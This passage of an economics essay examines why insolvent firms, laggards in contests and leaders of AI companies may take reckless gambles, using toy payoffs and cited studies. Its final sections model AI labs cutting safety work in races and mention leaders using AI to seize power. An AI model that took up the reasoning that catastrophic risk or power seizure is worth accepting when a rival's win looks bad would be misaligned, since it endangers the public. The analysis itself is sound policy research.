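| Insolvent firm gambles | 8 | 8.5 | 10 |

The owners of the insolvent firm would gamble even if V were zero, but a larger V makes them harder to deter. Suppose the gamble involves breaking the law, at an expected cost to them of 9. If V were zero, the gamble would be worth only 8 and they would obey the law, but if V were 10, the gamble would be worth 10 and they would break the law.

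The owners of an insolvent firm can still have reason to protect a valuable name rather than gamble if someone will put in new money. If the owners add 10, the firm can pay its debts and survive, leaving them with V − 10. They will prefer this to the gamble if V is above 22.5. This may be one reason distressed American banks raised new capital. But it works only if the owners have the money or can persuade an investor that V is real. The thrifts of the 1980s would have found this hard. Demsetz and colleagues point out that the growing trade in mortgage securities had made mortgage lending less profitable, so thrifts lost franchise value as well as capital.

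A firm can also sacrifice its reputation before it becomes insolvent. *Reputation and Discretion in Financial Contracting* (Boot, Greenbaum and Thakor, 1993) studies promises that the law does not enforce, such as some bank commitments to lend. A firm builds a reputation by keeping these promises, but when it is short of money it can break one, preserving its financial capital while damaging its reputation. This flexibility is useful, but it can leave the firm with less reason to be careful later. The solvent firm in our example refuses the gamble when V is 4. If broken promises reduce V to 1, it accepts, unless breaking them saved it more than 1.5.

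The firm may lose V even if it keeps its promises. Baghai, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Talent in Distressed Firms*, found that Swedish companies lost their most skilled workers as they approached bankruptcy. To check that distress was the cause, they studied exporters hit by currency movements and found that talented workers left the highly indebted ones. If a firm's future profits depend on those workers, its owners may have little left to protect by the time failure looks likely.

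### A reputation that outlives the firm

Let r be the value of the reputation an owner keeps after closing an insolvent firm honestly and handing the remaining 90 to its creditors. Suppose an owner who gambles and fails loses that reputation, and that V already includes the reputation of one who succeeds. Closing the firm is then worth r, and the gamble is still worth 8 + 0.2V. The owner will refuse the gamble if r is greater than 8 + 0.2V, so the wish to protect a reputation can prevent the gamble only if that reputation would survive the firm's closure.

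This calculation assumes that outsiders can tell an honest failure from a failed gamble. If they cannot, an owner who gambles and loses may also keep r, so r has to be much larger to deter him. The table assumes that V is 10.

| Chance that outsiders recognise a failed gamble | r needed to deter the owner |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | more than 10 |
| 50 percent | more than about 17 |
| 0 | more than 50 |

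Forgiving every failure can also make a solvent firm more reckless. If its owner keeps r even after losing a gamble, the V needed to restrain him rises from 2.5 to 2.5 + r. The best deterrent is therefore to treat honest failure much better than reckless failure, which requires someone to find out why the firm failed.

An owner who has already lied to his creditors can no longer fail honestly, so r was probably close to zero for Leeson in January 1995 and Bankman-Fried in June 2022.

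### Managers and their careers

A hired manager usually owns only a small part of the firm, so his career may matter more to him than profit from the gamble. Suppose the manager of the insolvent firm owns 5 percent of its shares, V is zero, and keeping his job is worth 4 to him. The gamble is then worth 1.2 to him, with 0.4 from his shares and 0.8 from the chance of keeping his job. He will close the firm if r is above 1.2, while a sole owner would close it only if r were above 8.

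Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, showed that managers who want to build a reputation favour relatively safe projects. Bondholders share this preference, even though it is shareholders who hire and fire the managers. Shareholders can benefit too, because lenders will lend more when a manager known to be cautious makes the owners' promise to avoid risk more believable.

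Paying managers in shares may not be enough to make them gamble. *Measuring Investment Distortions when Risk-Averse Managers Decide Whether to Undertake Risky Projects* (Parrino and Poteshman) uses a model with figures from public companies and finds that risk-averse managers paid in shares still preferred safe projects, even though risky ones could bring gains at creditors' expense. *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) likewise argues that cautious managers can offset some of the temptation to take risks that deposit insurance creates for bank owners.

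But the wish to keep his job can make a manager careful while the firm is sound and still lead him to gamble when it is failing, because caution would then cost him the job anyway. Ben-David and colleagues cite Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Ruin* (1991) for the argument that chief executives avoid financial distress because they are likely to lose their positions in a bankruptcy. They add that managers who have no profitable projects may choose risky ones for the chance of keeping their jobs.

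A reform in South Korea provides unusually good evidence about managers' caution. Until 2006, managers had to resign when their company filed for bankruptcy, and a court-appointed trustee took over. The reform let them stay while the company reorganised. Schoenherr (2018), in *Managers’ Personal Bankruptcy Cost and Risk-Taking*, found that bankrupt companies replaced their managers in 95 percent of cases before the reform and 12 percent afterwards. None of the managers in his sample who lost their jobs under the old system returned to a management-level post.

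Schoenherr compared the riskiest fifth of companies, which had the most reason to care about bankruptcy rules, with the safest fifth. After the reform, the risky companies' debt as a share of assets rose by 3.4 percentage points more than the safe companies' did, and their annual investment rose by 2.7 points more. They also spent more on research. Lenders charged them relatively higher interest, so they probably borrowed more because their managers were more willing to, rather than because credit was cheaper. The changes were larger at companies with younger managers, who had more years of earnings to lose.

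Much of this extra risk seems to have been worthwhile. Profits rose more at the risky companies, and the rise came from those that increased their investment the most. So the old system had probably discouraged good projects as well as bad ones.

The study provides less evidence about companies that were already doomed. Schoenherr cites earlier theoretical work in which making bankruptcy harsher for managers and shareholders can worsen risk-shifting at distressed firms. In our example, the old Korean system kept r very low, which gave the manager of a healthy company a strong reason to avoid bankruptcy but the manager of an insolvent one little reason to close it early.

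Directors also seem to change their behaviour when failure harms them less than they had feared. *It's Not So Bad* reports that companies took more risk after one of their directors went through a bankruptcy on another company's board. The effect was concentrated among directors whose bankruptcy experience was shorter and cheaper. The extra risks were not necessarily excessive, so this is better evidence that people respond to the personal consequences of failure than that a mild bankruptcy leads to gambling.

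### Personal liability and the City of Glasgow Bank

Making owners pay all of a firm's debts would seem to remove the reason to gamble. If the firm has assets of 90 and debts of 100, an owner with unlimited liability loses 10 by playing safe. If he takes the gamble, he gains 40 one time in five and loses 40 otherwise, so he loses 24 on average.

However, an owner cannot pay more than he has. If his private fortune is 20, playing safe leaves him with 10. The gamble leaves him with 60 one time in five and nothing otherwise, an average of 12, so he will accept it. He would refuse only if his fortune were above 22.5. Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he cannot pay for the harm he could cause, and a large enough loss can make even a rich person judgment-proof.

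The City of Glasgow Bank, which collapsed in October 1878, had 1,200 shareholders whose unlimited liability gave them a strong reason to want a cautious bank. It nevertheless made large loans on poor security and speculated in Australasian farming, mining shares and American railways. Its management falsified the accounts, reported gold the bank did not have and secretly used its money to support the share price. In June 1878 the bank declared a 12 percent dividend. On its last day of business, its £100 shares were selling for £236, although its debts exceeded its assets by more than £6 million.

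That shortfall came to more than £5,000 per shareholder, or about £500,000 at 2025 prices. It ruined all but 254 of the shareholders. Depositors lost nothing, because the shareholders had to pay. In January 1879 the bank's manager and six directors stood trial, and the court sent two of the men to prison for eighteen months and the other five for eight months.

Unlimited liability did not protect the shareholders because they did not know what they were liable for. It may also have made depositors less watchful, because they could rely on the shareholders' wealth much as later savers relied on deposit insurance. Any director who owned shares was liable too, but once the loss exceeded his wealth, a further loss would cost him little. He could also expect disgrace and prison if the accounts became public, so he had a strong reason to keep the bank open.

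The bank's speculative investments may have caused its losses, or they may have been attempts to recover earlier ones. The collapse shows that liability restrains a firm poorly when the people who would have to pay cannot see the risks. One collapse does not show that unlimited liability is useless, because gambles that liability prevented at other banks would have left little trace.

### Boards and supervisors

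A board of directors can dismiss a reckless manager, but the company's shareholders may want the gamble. Ben-David and colleagues cite a study by Beltratti and Stulz, which found that banks with more shareholder-friendly governance performed worse in the global financial crisis. They also cite evidence that American banks took more risk when shareholders, rather than managers, had control. A stronger board may therefore help against a manager who is hiding losses, but it could lead to more risk-taking if the manager is more cautious than the shareholders.

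Bank supervisors can make franchise value a stronger restraint by closing a bank before that value has gone, because the owners then know they could lose it while it is still worth something. Ben-David and colleagues credit this point to Buser, Chen and Kane (1981). Demsetz and colleagues add that the FDIC usually looks for a buyer willing to take over all of a failed bank's assets and debts. This can preserve some of the bank's value for its customers, though a new owner may not be able to replace the relationships that the old bank built with its borrowers over many years.

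## Does fear of losing a decisive contest lead to the same gamble?

Fear of losing a decisive contest can lead to the same gamble, even when the gambler will bear all his own losses. This depends on how much second place is worth and whether a failed bet would forfeit it. The owners of an insolvent firm get nothing by playing safe, but someone who loses a contest may remain rich, solvent and respected, and so have good reason to accept defeat rather than gamble.

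### Needing a fixed sum

Suppose a gambler has $25 of his own money and needs $100, and any smaller sum is useless to him. He can make as many even-money bets as he likes, but he has only a 45% chance of winning each one.

| What he stakes each time | Chance of reaching 100 | Average number of bets | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 in 10 million | 250 | 250 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 44 | 218 |
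| 25 | 18.0% | 2.8 | 70 |
| Everything he has | 20.3% | 1.45 | 47.5 |

The figures come from formulas that Siegrist derives for this game in *How to Gamble If You Must*. At these odds, the casino keeps an average of one tenth of what the gambler stakes. If he bets 1 at a time, he stakes 250 on average before he finishes, so he loses an average of 25, which is all he has. If he bets everything, he stakes 25 and then, if he wins, another 50. His stakes then average 47.5, so he loses an average of 4.75 and keeps 20.25. Since he must end with either 100 or nothing, an average of 20.25 means a 20.25 percent chance of success. He therefore does best by staking as little as possible in total.

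Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved the general result in a 1965 book. In what they called bold play, a gambler always stakes his whole fortune or just enough to reach the target, whichever is smaller. If the odds are unfavourable, no strategy gives a better chance of success, though others can do equally well. For example, a gambler who has 30 and wants 100 could stake 20 to aim for 50 first, instead of staking all 30, and his chance of reaching 100 would be the same. The theorem assumes that he can bet as much as he wants. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* proves that bold play is not always best when the casino caps the size of a bet.

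When the odds are favourable, the advice reverses, and someone with a good plan and plenty of time should be patient. If our gambler won each bet with probability 0.55, betting 1 at a time would get him to 100 more than 99 percent of the time, while staking everything would succeed only 30 percent of the time.

This gambler bears all his own losses, unlike owners with limited liability. He gambles because finishing with 24 is no better for him than finishing with nothing.

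### Running out of time

A deadline can make bold play the best choice even when the odds favor the gambler. Suppose he wins each bet with probability 0.55 but has time for only two bets. To turn 25 into 100, he must stake everything both times, which gives him a 30 percent chance of success. Without a deadline, he could make small bets and succeed 99 percent of the time.

Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, worked out how an investor can maximize the chance of reaching a given sum by a fixed date. With a single stock, the best policy amounts to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed amount if the price ends above a certain level and nothing otherwise. The size of the bet depends on how much more the investor needs and how much time is left. Suppose an investor has 25, needs 100, can borrow without interest, and trades a stock whose price typically moves by about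 20 percent a year. Under this policy, he would hold stock worth about 160 with a year left, and about 320 if he still had only 25 with three months left.

Someone with a fixed goal and fixed opportunities would bet less if he had more time, so doubling his bets near a deadline doesn't show that he has become more desperate in temperament or that his investments have got worse. If the deadline can move, extending it may make the gamble unnecessary. A firm that is already insolvent and losing money has no equivalent remedy.

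### What second place is worth

A contest resembles a target set by a rival's position. Suppose a competitor trails by 10 with one move left, and the leader stays where it is. The competitor can either gain 2 for sure, which leaves it 8 behind, or take a gamble that gains 12 with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses 10. The gamble loses 5.6 on average. But if only first place is rewarded, the competitor should take it, because it offers a 20 percent chance of winning instead of none, and finishing 20 behind is no worse than finishing 8 behind.

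Now let second place be worth a share *s* of first place. If a failed gamble forfeits second place, playing safe is worth *s* and gambling is worth 0.2, so the laggard gambles only when *s* is below 0.2. But a failed gamble may not always have that effect. Let *d* be the chance that it does. The laggard then gambles when

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *d*) × *s* > *s*.

| Chance that a failed gamble forfeits second place | The laggard gambles if second place is worth less than |
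|---|---|
| 100% | 20% of first place |
| 50% | 33% of first place |
| 25% | 50% of first place |
| 0 | 100% of first place |

A generous second prize therefore does not restrain the laggard in a two-competitor race, who will collect it however badly the gamble goes. With more competitors, a failed gamble may drop the laggard below second place and lose it that prize.

How the organiser divides the prize can also affect people who start level. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) studies players who each start with the same sum, gamble with it in private and stop when they choose. A player who reaches zero is out. Rewards depend only on how the players' final sums rank. The table applies Nutz and Zhang's formulas to ten players who start with 100 each and make only fair bets.

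| Who shares the prize equally | Median player's final sum | Best player's final sum, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top player | 2 | 526 |
| The top three | 30 | 304 |
| Everyone except the last | 111 | 111 |

The players finish with an average of 100 in every row because the bets are fair. When only the top player earns anything, most players gamble until they have almost nothing left. Christian Seel and Philipp Strack, who devised this winner-takes-all version, found that players can lose a lot on average even when the odds are only slightly unfavourable, because they keep betting for so long.

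Whether this is bad depends on what the organiser wants. Nutz and Zhang show that someone who cares only about the best entry, such as a client holding an architecture competition, should give the whole prize to the winner. A cautious employer who is affected by the results of all ten players does better with more equal rewards when the odds are unfavourable.

### Races in which both sides choose their risks

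In a longer race, the leader can respond to what the laggard does. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) considers two players who can change how variable their progress is but not its average. Patient players take risks when far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks while the race is close, and one of them soon becomes dominant.

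These last results concern risks that don't lower the average return. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, named after the desperate long throw in American football, asks whether a laggard would also accept a risk that does. Two contestants pay a running cost to stay in a race. Only the one in front can win at any moment, and a safe plan moves both forward at the same speed. The laggard will never catch up with the safe plan, so it takes the risky option for as long as it stays in the race, however low the average return.

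The laggard can also quit, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. It quits when it falls too far behind, and it quits at a smaller gap if the risky option is worse or the prize is smaller relative to the cost of competing. If the option is bad enough, the laggard gives up almost as soon as it loses the lead. The owners of an insolvent bank under forbearance have no such reason to quit, because they save nothing by closing it while depositors are paying for it to stay open.

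Liu also finds a case in which the leader gambles. Suppose the risky option brings slightly faster progress on average than the safe one, but not enough that a contestant without a rival would choose it. The leader will play safe while the race is close and take the risk when the laggard is about to quit. A lucky result would drive the laggard out, and an unlucky one would probably still leave the leader ahead. If the risky option is much better than the safe one, both contestants take it throughout. A bold move by a leader may therefore reflect confidence or a good opportunity rather than fear of being overtaken.

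A laggard's choice can differ from the leader's in more than its risk. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000), firms choose which line of research to pursue, and the laggard avoids the leader's. Suppose two firms are looking for the same drug. Method A works with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.4, independently, and any firm that uses a method gets the same result. If the leader uses A and the laggard copies it, the laggard never wins, because the leader gets there first whenever A works. If the laggard uses B, it wins when B works and A does not, which happens 16 percent of the time. The laggard therefore chooses the less promising method, and the leader tends to pull further ahead.

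The laggard's long shot may still benefit society, even if it is wasteful for the firm, unless the research can also do harm. The chance that the drug appears is 60 percent if both firms use A and 76 percent if each uses a different method. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) likewise finds that a follower is more likely to pick a riskier path to an invention than a safer one that requires the same effort on average.

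### Fund managers at mid-year

Investors tend to put new money into the investment funds with the best recent annual results, and managers usually earn more from a larger fund, so each calendar year works somewhat like a contest among managers. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, examined 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased their volatility in the following months by more than the leaders did. The effect became stronger as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance.

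Jeffrey Busse challenged this finding in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001). Brown and his co-authors had measured volatility from monthly returns, which give only a few observations in each half of the year. Busse used daily returns and found no such tendency among the laggards. He attributed the earlier result to a bias that can arise in the monthly measure when a fund's returns on successive days are correlated.

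Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, offered a reason why fund managers who are behind at mid-year might behave differently from year to year. When markets have done well, the top funds attract plenty of new money and few managers lose their jobs. Managers who were behind in those years took more risk relative to the leaders. When markets have done badly, there is less to win and dismissal is more likely, and managers who were behind took less risk than the leaders.

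For a laggard, keeping his job is like second place in the example, because it is worth protecting and a failed gamble could lose it. The managers who feared dismissal still had a good chance of avoiding it by being cautious. The manager of a failing firm, by contrast, will lose his job unless a gamble saves the firm. A test that combined good and bad years could find very little, because managers' responses in the two kinds of year would partly cancel out.

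### Weightlifters and goalkeepers

Funds disclose only the results of their managers' decisions, but weightlifters have to announce the weight they intend to lift. They get three attempts at each of two types of lift, and a heavier weight improves their score if they succeed but makes failure more likely. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses these announcements to separate risk-taking from performance. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far down the rankings took less.

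This is roughly what we would expect if a gamble is worthwhile only when it could change the outcome. A lifter in third place may win by adding a few kilograms, but one in fifteenth place could not lift enough to win a medal. Liu's laggards similarly gamble while they can still catch the leader and quit when they can't. Genakos and Pagliero also found that lifters near the top performed worse than expected, despite having more to gain. A leader's failed lift is therefore weak evidence of recklessness, since he may just have been nervous.

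In ice hockey, losing by two goals is usually no worse than losing by one. A team that is behind can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, leaving its net empty. Clifford Asness and Aaron Brown estimated in *Pulling the Goalie* (2018) that each side has about a 0.65 percent chance of scoring in ten seconds of ordinary play. When one team removes its goalkeeper, its chance rises to about 2 percent, but its opponent's rises to about 4.3 percent.

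An ice hockey team that replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker concedes more goals than it scores, on average. But if the team is one goal behind with a minute left, removing the goalkeeper raises its chance of scoring the next goal from about 4 percent to about 10 percent. The team also becomes much more likely to lose by two goals, but that is hardly worse than losing by one. Asness and Brown calculated that a team one goal behind should remove its goalkeeper with about six minutes left, but coaches typically waited until the last minute or two.

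Coaches do take the gamble, but much later than they should. One explanation Asness and Brown consider is that a heavy defeat after an unusual decision hurts a coach's reputation more than a narrow defeat after a conventional one. Conceding again does not hurt the team, but it may hurt the coach. In a contest between organisations, it therefore matters who makes the decision and what that person would lose.

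*The Risk of Caution* describes three experiments in which master's students in business chose which hypothetical research projects to fund. Most participants chose safer projects, even though the payments disproportionately favoured riskier ones. These results do not refute the models of laggards, because the students were not trying to recover from behind and the projects were hypothetical. But they suggest that people may not gamble just because the prizes reward it.

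### What the loser keeps

The owners of a solvent firm that is losing a race still have something to lose, unlike the owners of an insolvent one. If each firm could take a gamble with a 20% chance of success, the insolvent firm's owners would accept, because they get nothing by playing safe. The solvent firm would be worth 100 if it won the race, 40 if it played safe and came second, and nothing if the gamble failed. Its owners would refuse, because gambling is worth 20 on average and playing safe is worth 40.

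The loser's payoff of 40 has to include everything the loser keeps, not just this year's prize. A company that fails to launch the first version of a product may still sell a cheaper version, supply the winner, or use its staff and money to compete for the next product. Finishing second this year is worth more if there is another race next year. A contest is decisive here only if losing it rules out most of these options.

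If the laggard's managers wrongly believe that second place is worth nothing, they will take the gamble and cost their own shareholders 20 on average, without necessarily cheating a lender or an insurer. Better information about what happens to losers could stop them. This kind of mistake has no close parallel in the arithmetic of insolvency, where better information would only confirm to the firm's owners that caution will earn them nothing.

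But managers may also want to win for its own sake. Christopher To, Gavin Kilduff and colleagues found that rivalry makes people more likely to take risks, according to NYU's Stern business school. A manager who hates a particular competitor may value second place much less than the company's accounts would suggest, and so might gamble with a company that is rich and in no danger.

If a laggard has borrowed, losing the race can bankrupt it. Suppose the solvent laggard borrows 45 to stay in the race. If it comes second, its 40 of assets will not cover the debt and its owners will get nothing. If it gambles and wins, they will keep 55. The gamble is now worth 11 to them on average, so they will take it, even though the race and the gamble itself have not changed. A laggard that paid for its research by selling shares instead would still have a reason to settle for second place.

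A solvent loser can also pay for the harm it causes, so liability deters it more effectively than it deters an insolvent firm. Suppose the laggard would keep its 40 even after a failed gamble, perhaps because strangers would suffer most of the damage. Gambling is then worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52 to the laggard, compared with 40 for playing safe. If a court would make it pay 20 after a failure, the gamble's value drops to 36 and the laggard refuses it. Liability would not deter the laggard if nobody could trace the harm back to it.

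## Do the leaders of AI companies have reason to gamble?

The leaders of an AI company that is falling behind may have reason to cut back on safety work, because winning could be worth a great deal to them and strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. The strength of that reason depends largely on what they would keep if they lost, which outsiders can only guess. They have much less reason to try to seize power unlawfully, and their taking commercial risks is not evidence that they would try.

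### Three kinds of gamble

An AI company's leaders could gamble with its money, for example by ordering more computing power than the company can pay for unless sales grow very fast. They could train or release AI systems with less safety work than they would do without rivals. Or they could use AI to take political power. The summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists leaders of the most advanced AI projects among the people most likely to attempt this, along with heads of state and military officials.

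| | Staking the company's money | Cutting safety work | Seizing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears most of the loss if it fails | Shareholders and lenders | Users and strangers | The public and the plotters |
| What the leader probably keeps after failing | Private wealth and some standing | Depends on the harm and on whether anyone traces it | Very little |
| Who could refuse to go along | Investors | Employees, the board, regulators | Anyone whose help the plan needs |

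A founder who spends investors' money on a long shot they knew about has broken no law, and the long shot may be a sound investment. We can infer little from this about whether he would endanger strangers, and almost nothing about whether he would overthrow a government. But financial risk can lead to less safety work, because a company committed to huge bills may need to release its products sooner.

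### A race in which caution is costly

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

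A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, but it also measures how little second place is worth to a team. A team with an enmity of 0.5 values second place half as much as first.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and second place is worth half of first. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. The laggard will do so, because winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to it and letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The leader can prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.4. The laggard would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth no more than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. The leader therefore wins with a safety level of 0.4, which means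 a 60 percent chance of disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Second place is worth | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Half of first place | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| 80% of first place | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In this version, the leader takes the risk and the laggard never wins. The laggard still matters because it would take a risk if the leader were more careful.

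The danger is lower if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With *n* teams whose capabilities lie between 0 and *µ*, the chance of disaster is then

1 − *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*. If *µ* is 1 and second place is worth nothing, two teams have a 50 percent chance of disaster and five have an 80 percent chance. If second place is worth half of first, two teams take every precaution, but five still have a 60 percent chance of disaster. A larger *µ* makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than skimping.

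If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters enough, adding teams makes the race safer. The weak teams take the risks in this version of the race, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that every team can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, has the same enmity towards the others and chooses only once. The model is more useful for showing the direction of effects. For example, making second place less valuable never makes the race safer in the model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a related result, that races between states are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

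### When the laggard takes the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states developing a dangerous technology, each at one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level and must decide whether to deploy what it has or wait and learn more. Deploying a more capable version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can win without any risk.

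A laggard deploys early if it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology still has a fair chance of winning. If either condition fails, it holds back. A close race can be safer than an uneven one, because a laggard that catches up can get the same performance from technology it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare the contestants to runners near the finish. Runners who are level have no need to cheat and those far behind give up, but one who is slightly too far behind may cut a corner.

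As in the simpler contests, the value of second place matters. Suppose a laggard that waits will certainly come second. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *p*, loses everything in a disaster with probability *d*, and otherwise still comes second. It gambles when second place is worth less than *p* ÷ (*p* + *d*) times the value of first place.

| Chance that the gamble wins | Chance that it causes a disaster | The laggard gambles if second place is worth less than |
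|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 75% of first place |
| 10% | 10% | 50% of first place |
| 2% | 10% | 17% of first place |

The leader may also take more risk when it expects a desperate laggard to deploy something dangerous, because it can end the race by deploying first. This motive disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it, but Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still hold in that case.

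In this model, safety research can make the race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, neither state uses its most capable technology while each attempt has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing disaster. If research reduces that chance to below about 17 percent, both states always use the technology, and the overall danger rises. Further improvements then make the race safer again.

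The model describes governments, which have no lenders and rarely face bankruptcy. It also leaves out the cost of research, so a contestant cannot run out of money. Staying in the race costs a company's owners money, so a company that is far behind may give up sooner than a state would, but it may also be less able to wait.

### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

Both models assume that a disaster is at least as bad for the gambler as losing the race. A real catastrophe might hurt other people far more than the gambler. Suppose a gamble has a 10 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster, as in the middle row of the table, but the laggard would keep 40 percent of the value of first place even after a disaster. It would then gamble if second place were worth less than 70 percent of first place, instead of less than 50 percent.

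Courts could narrow this gap by making the company pay, but only up to what it owns. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considered which AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, unless the disaster scared off their investors. xAI had the backing of Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, but because of limited liability he would not have had to pay its debts.

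So not all AI companies are judgment-proof. Trout had argued in earlier work that being judgment-proof was the industry's main problem, and was surprised to conclude that other distortions probably matter more. He doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

However, $20 billion is only a limit on insurance, and a disaster could do far more damage. Suppose a company worth $300 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $3 billion because it can lose no more than it is worth. Its owners would therefore refuse to spend $10 billion on removing the danger, even though this would save the public an expected $50 billion. Even the largest companies are judgment-proof against a catastrophe of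 this size, meaning that they could not pay the damages. Liability also gives companies no reason to avoid a disaster that would leave nobody able to sue.

Governments might further reduce the company's losses by rescuing an industry they consider essential. Trout notes that they might instead respond with harsh regulation, as they did after nuclear accidents, and a company that expects a backlash should count less on a rescue.

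### Fear of commercial failure

Franchise value gives a company reason to fear both a ruinous accident and running out of money. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company may take even more care than the public interest requires if an accident is the greater threat to its survival. If commercial failure is the greater threat, the company takes less care than we would expect from limited liability alone.

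Suppose a start-up has a 20 percent chance of commercial failure this year and, separately, a 2 percent chance of an accident that would destroy it. Three months of extra testing would halve the chance of an accident, but the delay would raise the chance of commercial failure to 23 percent.

| | Chance of surviving without the testing | Chance of surviving with it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 78.4% | 76.2% |
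| Rich company that can afford the delay | 98% | 99% |

The start-up skips the testing and the rich company does it, though both want only to survive. The start-up would also test if the delay raised its risk of commercial failure by half a percentage point instead of three. The prospect of future profits can therefore make a company less cautious or more cautious, depending on what threatens those profits most.

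Trout thinks commercial failure is the more pressing threat for many AI start-ups. They lose large sums and depend on investors who expect rapid growth, so a company that stalls may have to close or sell itself to a more aggressive owner. Trout argues from theory and the companies' finances, and does not measure how much safety work anyone has cut. He works for a company that insures AI risks, and he recommends compulsory insurance, although he states his employer did not fund the research.

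Competition encourages some safety work. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company that fixes the problem can win business. But they cannot easily tell when a company has reduced the chance of a rare catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, so a company that has fallen behind and wants to save time is more likely to cut that kind of work.

### What might hold them back

An AI company that comes second may remain solvent and still have a large business, but valuations alone are not enough to determine what second place is worth. The valuations that Trout collected from early 2025 put OpenAI at $300 billion, xAI at $80 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Investors may have expected all three to prosper. They could also have arrived at the same figures by believing that only one of the three would ever be worth anything, and giving OpenAI a 68 percent chance of being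 that one, xAI 18 percent and Anthropic 14 percent.

Rivals may be able to deliberately make second place more valuable. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose by breaking it. The rivals they study are again states, whereas companies that agreed to slow down together might also have to comply with competition law.

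Large parent companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft can survive losing because they have other sources of revenue, so their shareholders have little reason to risk everything on one contest. The head of an AI division may see it differently if he would lose his job for coming second. His position is then closer to that of the fund managers who were behind at mid-year, and his incentive to gamble depends on whether he could keep his job by being cautious or only by winning.

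Founders have personal reasons for restraint. A rich founder can lose honestly and remain rich, and a well-known one may easily find investors for another company. His fame would also make it harder to escape blame for a catastrophe. These restraints are weaker if his fortune is mostly shares in the company, and weaker still if he has borrowed against them, as Iceland's bank owners had. A shortcut that causes no accident may never be discovered, so his reputation could survive most of the gambles he might take.

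Employees can refuse to help a leader gamble, and their threats to quit are believable because Californian law lets them leave for a competitor. In 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned. They clearly had power, but they used it to restore Altman against the board that was supposed to supervise him. Staff who own shares may also want the company to win as much as its founder does.

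A catastrophe could harm the gambler too, either directly or by ruining the industry's reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies realised that one careless operator could damage them all, so they set up a body to inspect one another's plants. AI companies have a similar shared interest. But each company would get all the benefit of its own shortcut and bear only part of the industry's loss. A company that expected to fail anyway would care little about the industry's future. The nuclear companies also had a regulator that could revoke their licences, and they organised themselves only after the accident.

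### If a rival's victory looks disastrous

A founder could discount nearly all of these restraints if he thought a rival's victory would be a disaster. In the race models, his enmity would be close to 1 and second place would be worth almost nothing to him. His fortune and reputation would not console him if he expected the winner to misuse its power or lose control of its AI. He would accept any gamble with some chance of winning, even if it was much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Neither model covers an enmity above 1, at which he would prefer a catastrophe to his rival's success.

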